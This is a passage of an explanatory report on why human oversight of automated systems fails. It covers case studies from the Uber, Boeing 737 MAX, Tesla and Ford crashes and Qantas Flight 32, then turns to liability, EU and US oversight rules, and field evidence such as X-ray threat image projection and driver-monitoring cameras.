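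| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

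The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new, stationary object. It also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard because its operators often met jaywalkers. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for people in the road, in effect leaving the problem to them.

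Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in any emergency that called for hard braking. Uber wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in during that second. But the car did not alert the operator when the second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

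At 44 mph, the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. An operator who took 2.4 seconds to respond, roughly the median in simulator studies, would have needed an alert about 4.5 seconds before impact. The alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Only an operator already watching the road could have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

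The operator could respond to an alert that came in time. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had warned her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". That term may understate how deliberate the distraction was, since she was already streaming a show when the car reached public roads. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which may have taught her that looking away was safe. Prosecutors later charged her, but the NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety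 culture had contributed to the crash.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test vehicles. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg or objected to the television show. Working alone, the operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

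Uber's software switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The two radar systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard Volvo again either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

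Supervisors could have discovered the operator's phone use from the camera facing her, but they seldom reviewed recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in Tempe, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

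Uber had benefited from running more cars with one operator in each. When it resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. Uber could probably have made most of these changes before the crash, though tests at 25 mph don't show whether the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

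### What Boeing told pilots about the 737 MAX

Unlike Uber's operator, who knew what to watch for, most pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX had never heard of the system whose failures they had to catch. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, and the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after 6 minutes, killing all 157.

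To stop MCAS, the pilots had to recognise what was happening and switch off the electric motor that adjusted the aircraft's tail. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised Boeing's assumptions about how fast they would do this. Boeing relied on federal guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Airline pilots would probably have needed longer, since they also had to deal with several other alarms and Boeing had left MCAS out of their flight manual.

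Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the new system. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. Drawing attention to a system that could push the nose down by itself would have made that requirement more likely.

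The contract does not prove that any particular employee withheld information for money. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports that the investigators found both deception by Boeing and mistakes by its engineers.

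The pilots had a strong reason to intervene because their own lives depended on it, but motivation could not make up for the information they lacked. Boeing's interests weakened the backstop, although the airlines employed the pilots and operated the aircraft. A manufacturer can therefore undermine a backstop in another organisation, which may not find out until the machine fails.

### Drivers using Autopilot and BlueCruise

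Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to attend to something else, as Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting inattentive drivers. Two years later, Tesla had not replied. Consumer Reports quotes a statement in which Tesla said it had updated its safeguards on all the hardware it had sold.

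In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a barrier meant to absorb impacts, on a highway in Mountain View, California. The crash killed the driver, Walter Huang, and is the subject of the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). A game was active on Huang's phone. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel, but a person can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The NTSB found this method ineffective. It also found that the alerts came too late to make Huang respond, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020).

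Ford's BlueCruise uses a more direct measure, tracking the driver's eyes with a camera. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which this monitoring failed. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. The table shows where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash.

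| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It therefore classified the driver in San Antonio as attentive until impact, although it had warned him twice in the preceding half-minute. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which would have exceeded the limit set by Euro NCAP, the European safety-testing programme. To earn its top rating, a system must detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and the count restarts only after the driver watches the road for two seconds.

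Eight days later in Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking used BlueCruise at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her car hit two stopped vehicles and killed their drivers. BlueCruise recorded that she was looking through the windscreen, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver look at a phone in that position, the system made the same mistake. After earlier crashes, the NTSB had called for safeguards to stop drivers using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for (*Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*), but BlueCruise still allowed hands-free driving in work zones.

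Ford, like Uber, had limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because at long range they may misidentify a sign or a bridge as a car. Ford did not expect its separate emergency braking system to work reliably in such conditions either, so the driver had to notice and avoid nearly every stationary vehicle. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit, though knowing about it would not have helped a driver who was looking at a screen. In Volvo's test-track experiments, some well-informed drivers hit an obstacle even while looking at it.

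Stricter monitoring would interrupt drivers more often, which might make a hands-free system less attractive to buyers. The NTSB did not attribute Ford's design to this motive, so the evidence that commercial interests conflicted with safety is much weaker for Ford than for Boeing.

### How the crew of Qantas Flight 32 took over

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 about four minutes after it left Singapore with 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes significant damage to the aircraft's structure and systems. Debris damaged about 650 wires. Automatic thrust control, some of the brakes and some of the flight controls stopped working. The aircraft's monitoring system produced a stream of warnings, each with its own procedure.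 The crew landed safely, and nobody on board was hurt.

The aircraft remained controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport instead of landing at once, and reviewed that decision often. They needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures, and landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst. The autopilot still worked, so the captain did not have to fly manually while solving other problems.

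The crew was also larger than usual because two senior captains were in the cockpit for a training exercise, in addition to the captain, first officer and relief pilot. The relief pilot could therefore go into the cabin to inspect the wing. A passenger there who flew for Qantas pointed out a fuel leak on the in-flight camera display. The five pilots had more than 72,000 flying hours between them, and each had completed a proficiency check in the previous seven weeks.

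The crew also had the authority to depart from the machine's instructions. They refused to transfer more fuel between tanks because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. Before landing, the captain disconnected the autopilot to test how the aircraft handled. When the autopilot disconnected itself a second time, at about 800 feet, the captain flew the rest of the approach manually.

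Even in this handoff, some information about the damage reached the pilots late. When cabin crew made an emergency call to report it, the pilots mistook the horn for another system warning and cancelled it. The crew was also lucky to have two extra pilots aboard for a training exercise, and hours rather than seconds to respond to the engine failure. The ATSB praised the crew's teamwork, but it's impossible to tell from a single success whether three pilots would have managed equally well.

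### Where the conditions for oversight failed

The table compares the cases using Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The ratings involve some judgement because the investigators did not use this framework.

| Case | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions | Whose interest weakened the backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Yes, until about 2 seconds before impact | Clear view of the road, but no useful alert | Poor | Doubtful | Uber's in running more cars, and the operator's in watching a show |
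| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, but only if pilots acted quickly | Poor, because Boeing had not described MCAS | No failure evident | Yes | Boeing's in avoiding simulator training |
| Tesla, Mountain View | Yes | Clear view, but late alerts | Poor | Doubtful | The driver's in playing a game |
| Ford, San Antonio | Yes | Clear view, but no alert in the last 8 seconds | Poor | No sign of a problem | None established |
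| Ford, Philadelphia | Yes | Clear view for about 5 seconds | Poor, partly because of alcohol | Doubtful | The driver's in speeding and probably using a phone |
| Qantas Flight 32 | Yes, with damaged controls | Good after 50 minutes of checks | Yes | Yes | None |

Every operator had some means of intervening, so a law that required only a working brake or off switch would have prevented none of these crashes. The main failure in the road crashes was inattention, which a company can design for because it knows that some drivers will look away. The MAX pilots were attentive, and closer supervision would not have given them the information that Boeing left out.

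### Hindsight and silent saves

Investigators know that an accident followed, which can make an earlier decision look more reckless than it seemed at the time. They also look for decisions that, if made differently, would have changed the outcome. The ATSB defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. Many reasonable decisions can meet that test. Uber's tablet made recording easier, for example, and the company might have defended the change to one operator if nobody had been hurt.

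Physical tests reduce this problem. To find out whether an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg, NTSB investigators returned to the road at the same time of night, and police measured how far away a driver could see a person with a bicycle. But tests of one crash can't show what harm a safeguard would have caused on all the other trips. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. Without the one-second delay, needless braking might have caused more of these, and investigators of Herzberg's death would not count any collisions the delay prevented.

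Accident reports also leave out most successful interventions, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often operators catch dangerous errors. If operators caught 500 of every 1,000 errors instead of 999, investigators would have many more crashes to study, but in either case the operator would have failed in nearly all of them.

Some cases in which people corrected a machine's error come to light only because a crash follows. Huang had earlier caught Autopilot making the same steering error in the same area, and had told relatives it had happened several times, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Catching those errors may have made him more confident that he would catch the next one. Indonesian investigators found that another Lion Air crew had experienced the MCAS fault on the same aircraft the evening before it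 crashed. That crew switched off the electric motor and landed safely, but did not record this step in the aircraft's log, so the next crew could not learn from it.

Manufacturers do not always know when their cars crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia one when the NTSB contacted it. American manufacturers must report serious crashes that involve partial automation, but they can report only those they know about. Tesla, whose cars automatically send it crash data, filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total. The NTSB concluded that the database of these reports probably misses many crashes, so Tesla's large share is weak evidence that its system is more dangerous than others.

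To compare systems fairly, investigators would also need to know how far people drive with each one on. In 2017 the NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to make manufacturers report this mileage along with incidents and crashes. The regulator began collecting crash reports in 2021, but in 2026 the NTSB closed its recommendation and classified the regulator's response as unacceptable.

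## Who is held responsible when the human check fails

The NTSB can name the causes of a crash but can't punish anyone. Prosecutors, juries and regulators decide whom to hold responsible for a failure, and their decisions affect how much a company gains by strengthening a weak human check.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argued that an operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. This can happen without anyone intending it.

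One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room did not show the water level directly, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

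Safety rules, like headlines, can shift blame onto the human operator. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Elish argues that because the autopilot had met its certification standard, only the pilots could count as having malfunctioned.

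Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame straight after a highly publicised accident.

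The operators at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 made serious mistakes, and Elish argues only that they received too much of the blame. Elish studied a few famous accidents and how Americans perceived them, so the article can't show how often operators are blamed too much or how courts assign liability.

If a company can shift the cost of an error along with the blame, it gains less by fixing its system. Suppose the deployer in the earlier example, which loses £5,000 whenever an error escapes, could prevent 100 such errors with a £200,000 redesign. The redesign would save it £500,000, so it is worth buying. But if the deployer can avoid four-fifths of each loss by blaming the operator, the redesign saves it only £100,000, which is less than the redesign costs, although the errors do as much harm as before.

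Blaming the operator changes the company's incentives only if it lowers the company's costs. It may not, since victims may still sue the company and customers may leave.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

Days after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault", and did not rule out charges against the operator. Local county prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. The letter also recommended that police investigate the operator further, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

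A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced charges over the crash.

The operator deserved some of the blame, since she had been streaming a television show instead of watching the road. But Uber's managers had removed several safeguards before the crash, and none of those decisions led to a prosecution. One person's inattention captured on video is much easier to prove to a jury than the combined effect of many managers' choices.

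Uber still bore some of the consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum, and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed in December 2018, it had restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. The prosecutor didn't clear Uber until three months later, so the case can't show whether Uber would have done less if it had known that only the operator would face charges.

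### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal civil jury in Miami divided the blame for another crash between the driver and the manufacturer, Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek.

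Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies that the jury valued the whole harm at about $130 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owes about $243 million, almost six times its share of the compensation and nearly twice the total harm. This is the reverse of the redesign example, because a company that expects such verdicts gains more from preventing a crash than its share of the fault would suggest. One argument for punitive damages is that many victims never sue, so the awards to the few who win have to make up for what the company doesn't pay the others.

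Tesla has asked the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness rather than any defect, Curley (2026) reported on 9 November in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate reply that the jury heard enough evidence of defects and of the driver's false impression of Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million.

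Both drivers were distracted by a phone, but in one case only the operator was convicted, and in the other a jury made a huge award against the company. The outcomes differed partly because of who brought each case. A prosecutor looks for a person whose guilt they can prove beyond reasonable doubt. Injured people need only show that their account is more likely true than not, and their lawyers have good reason to gather evidence against whoever can afford to pay. The Florida jury also heard its case six years after the crash, long after the first headlines, which fits Elish's observation about the Therac-25.

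### Green's objections to oversight policies

A policy can shift responsibility to operators before anything goes wrong by allowing an agency to use an algorithm only if a person checks it. Green sorted 41 policies on government algorithms into three groups and found a weakness in each.

| What the policy does | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made solely by a machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token human check |
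| Stresses that staff can use their discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
| Requires "meaningful" human oversight | 7 | None of the policies defines it, and explanations and training don't reliably produce it |

Some of the policies also contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

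Green's second objection is that these policies move accountability from the people who choose and sell an algorithm to those who have to use it. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that error rate the officers had good reason to check the match, so they deserved some blame, but the department's leaders had chosen to rely on a tool they knew was nearly always wrong.

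Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first rule out uses that violate people's rights however accurate the algorithm is. They would then consider how far the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work.
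- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the other cases people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to test it, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the job, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need similar approval from the city council to use surveillance technology.

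One reply to Green is that designers can build effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that describe what an operator would need, and some evidence suggests that designers can supply part of it. Warnings from other AIs improved physicians' reasoning in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and screeners in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores. Green accepts that better design will probably help but doubts that it can solve the problem, because judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Even perfect checking would not justify an algorithm with an unjust purpose, and could make such an algorithm harder to oppose.

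The two positions are closer than they look, since Green's proposal permits human oversight once an agency has evidence that it works. Getting evidence that applies to the real job is harder. Polish job-centre counsellors might have corrected many profiles in an experiment that gave them plenty of time and no supervisor to fear. A test would need to include their workload, their targets and the consequences of an override to show how they would behave at work. Green's approval process is also meant for government agencies, so it would not apply to a private insurer.

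### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the best-known restriction on solely automated decisions. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, it applies only if nobody takes part in the decision, so a company could avoid it by having an employee click "approve".

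Regulators and judges have tried to close this gap. Official guidance requires human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an employee approve whatever the score suggests is therefore no longer a reliable defence.

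These interpretations give deployers a reason to show that their reviewers do real work, but they don't regulate what reviewers gain or lose by disagreeing. Green notes that some guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A deployer could respond by setting a quota for overrides. If the algorithm were very accurate, most of the overrides needed to fill that quota would be mistakes.

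The EU's AI Act is more specific about what an operator needs. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer. Under Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the provider must supply the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to meet the last requirement with a warning in the manual, but knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

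The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A regulator could use these logs to find reviewers who approve a case every second or so.

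The word "support" could include enough time for each case, but Article 26 doesn't mention workload, speed targets, pay or discipline for overrides. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. As the models of checking showed, a fine on the deployer affects the operator's decisions only if the deployer changes the operator's job.

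None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles without changing their text, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate laws cover cars and aircraft.

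Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A company that sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff about AI, so companies must now support their employees' learning but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

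### American rules on insurers' reviewers

Some American states have passed laws aimed at the practices alleged against Cigna and UnitedHealth. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make the decision after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.

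A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would break these laws. But the laws don't limit how many cases a doctor has to review in an hour, or stop an insurer from ranking doctors by speed. Federal law also generally prevents states from applying such rules to Medicare Advantage plans, in which naviHealth worked, or to health plans that employers fund themselves, which include many of those Cigna runs.

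An older federal rule, issued under the Affordable Care Act, does address the reviewer's incentives. It bars most private health plans from basing the hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal of people who decide claims on how likely they are to support a denial. This would forbid a bonus for each denial, but it is less clear whether it would forbid a scorecard like Cigna's, which measured speed. Cigna could argue that the scorecard did not directly reward denials, even though denying a claim was the fastest way to clear it.

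### Whether liability makes operators careful

One argument for holding operators liable is that accountability changes behaviour. In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation, participants who had to answer for their accuracy missed fewer of the automation's failures. The same follows from the break-even rule, since an operator who personally bore the deployer's £5,000 loss would have the same threshold for checking as the deployer, an error rate of 0.075 per cent.

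If a poor display or a late alarm makes the check catch only 1 per cent of errors instead of 80, the threshold rises to 6 per cent. A careful operator would then rationally skip the check on most machines, even if that looked unfair after an accident. Greater liability could still persuade some operators to check, but they would miss 99 of every 100 errors. The deployer or the manufacturer has to improve the display or the alarm, so penalizing them is more likely to prevent the next failure.

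Liability can also lead operators to choose whichever decision is easier to defend afterwards. Judges facing competitive elections and Polish job-centre counsellors both seem to have avoided the mistake that others were most likely to notice and trace back to them. A hospital that disciplined doctors only for ignoring correct AI advice would probably lead them to agree with wrong advice more often too.

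The opposing worry is that holding manufacturers liable excuses careless operators. A manufacturers' association argues that the Tesla verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a financial interest in the answer. The lawyers have the better argument where distraction is predictable and the manufacturer can detect it cheaply, because better monitoring is just as useful when the driver is reckless.

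Drivers also have strong reasons to be careful whoever pays the damages, because they could die in a crash. Claims reviewers face no such danger, so without personal liability, their reasons to check would come mainly from conscience and from how their employer pays and judges them. Making the employer pay for wrongful denials would give it a reason to reward careful reviews, but if only the reviewer had to pay, the employer would be free to keep its speed targets.

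## Field evidence on handoffs designed to work

Some regulators and employers have tried to give operators better reasons to intervene, while others have only made intervening easier. Their records cover years of real work, but few come from randomised trials.

### False threats in airport X-rays

An airport screener may never see a real bomb. *Threat image projection* (TIP), which many countries require, adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Missing one of these projections harms nobody. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

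In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether TIP scores measure real skill. They analysed nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The airport also ran covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners detected the items in 79 per cent of these tests. Those with a TIP score one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of success, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. TIP is also much easier to run than covert tests, since the data contained about a thousand projections for every covert test.

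TIP can affect screeners' incentives as well as their ability. The European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. These rewards are similar to the bonus for catching seeded errors that Yin and colleagues proposed.

Such consequences are fair only if the scores are precise. By a common standard in psychological testing, a screener at the start of the study had to see about 160 projections before their score was reliable enough to have consequences for them. By the end, the number had risen to 324, and 82 per cent of screeners had seen fewer than that in six months. An airport that penalised low scores at that point would have punished some screeners whose scores were low by chance.

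Scores had become less informative because nearly everyone was doing well. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned the pictures. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures but only about 250 objects, each shown from four angles. The average screener saw about 690 projections a year, enough to see each object more than once. Screeners also did better on projections than in covert tests, perhaps because some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated about a third of a sample of projections as unrealistic.

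TIP scores also count only hits, so screeners could raise their score by flagging every doubtful bag. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

The study did not compare screeners with and without TIP, so it does not establish that TIP improves detection. The airport projected threats onto 2.9 per cent of bags, a rate at which laboratory volunteers still miss many targets. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the closest evidence that more frequent threats help, an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's team. Airport screeners searched five sets of images, and threats were common only in the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. A short burst of frequent projections before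 a shift might therefore improve detection more than the same number spread over a day.

### Cameras that watch drivers

Ford's driver-monitoring camera failed to recognise a distracted driver in San Antonio, but other monitoring systems have changed drivers' behaviour, especially when someone other than the driver sees the results.

In a 2017 study of commercial transport drivers, Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues tested cameras that silently recorded signs of fatigue against cameras that also set off an alarm in the cab. Compared with silent recording, fatigue events were 66 per cent less common with the alarm and 95 per cent less common when the employer also received immediate reports.

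The alarm helps drowsy drivers notice their drowsiness. Reports to the employer also give drivers a reason to arrive rested, though part of the benefit may come from managers telling tired drivers to stop. Private motorists have no employer to receive such reports. The study is limited as evidence about handoffs because these drivers were doing all the driving themselves and one of the researchers worked for the camera's manufacturer. A camera also can't detect a driver who watches the road but expects the car to brake, like many of those who crashed on Volvo's test track.

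### Practice for pilots

Airlines have pilots practise in simulators, as Bainbridge advised, and pilots must pass regular checks there. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors.

Pilots may need to practise the mental skills of flying more than manual control. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to keep these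 skills better. These results suggest that pilots who fly manually but still rely on the displays to navigate are practising the skill that lasts best.

Routine simulator sessions can also become too predictable. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded consistently when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses varied much more when it came as a surprise. Airlines can make the exercises less predictable but, as Bainbridge conceded, they can't rehearse every fault.

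Simulator practice does little to change pilots' interests, and it hardly needs to, because pilots already have a very strong reason to keep the aircraft safe.

### Making it safe to intervene

A factory worker who stops production may have to answer for the delay. Toyota deals with this by treating a stop as a request for help. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes over. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area.

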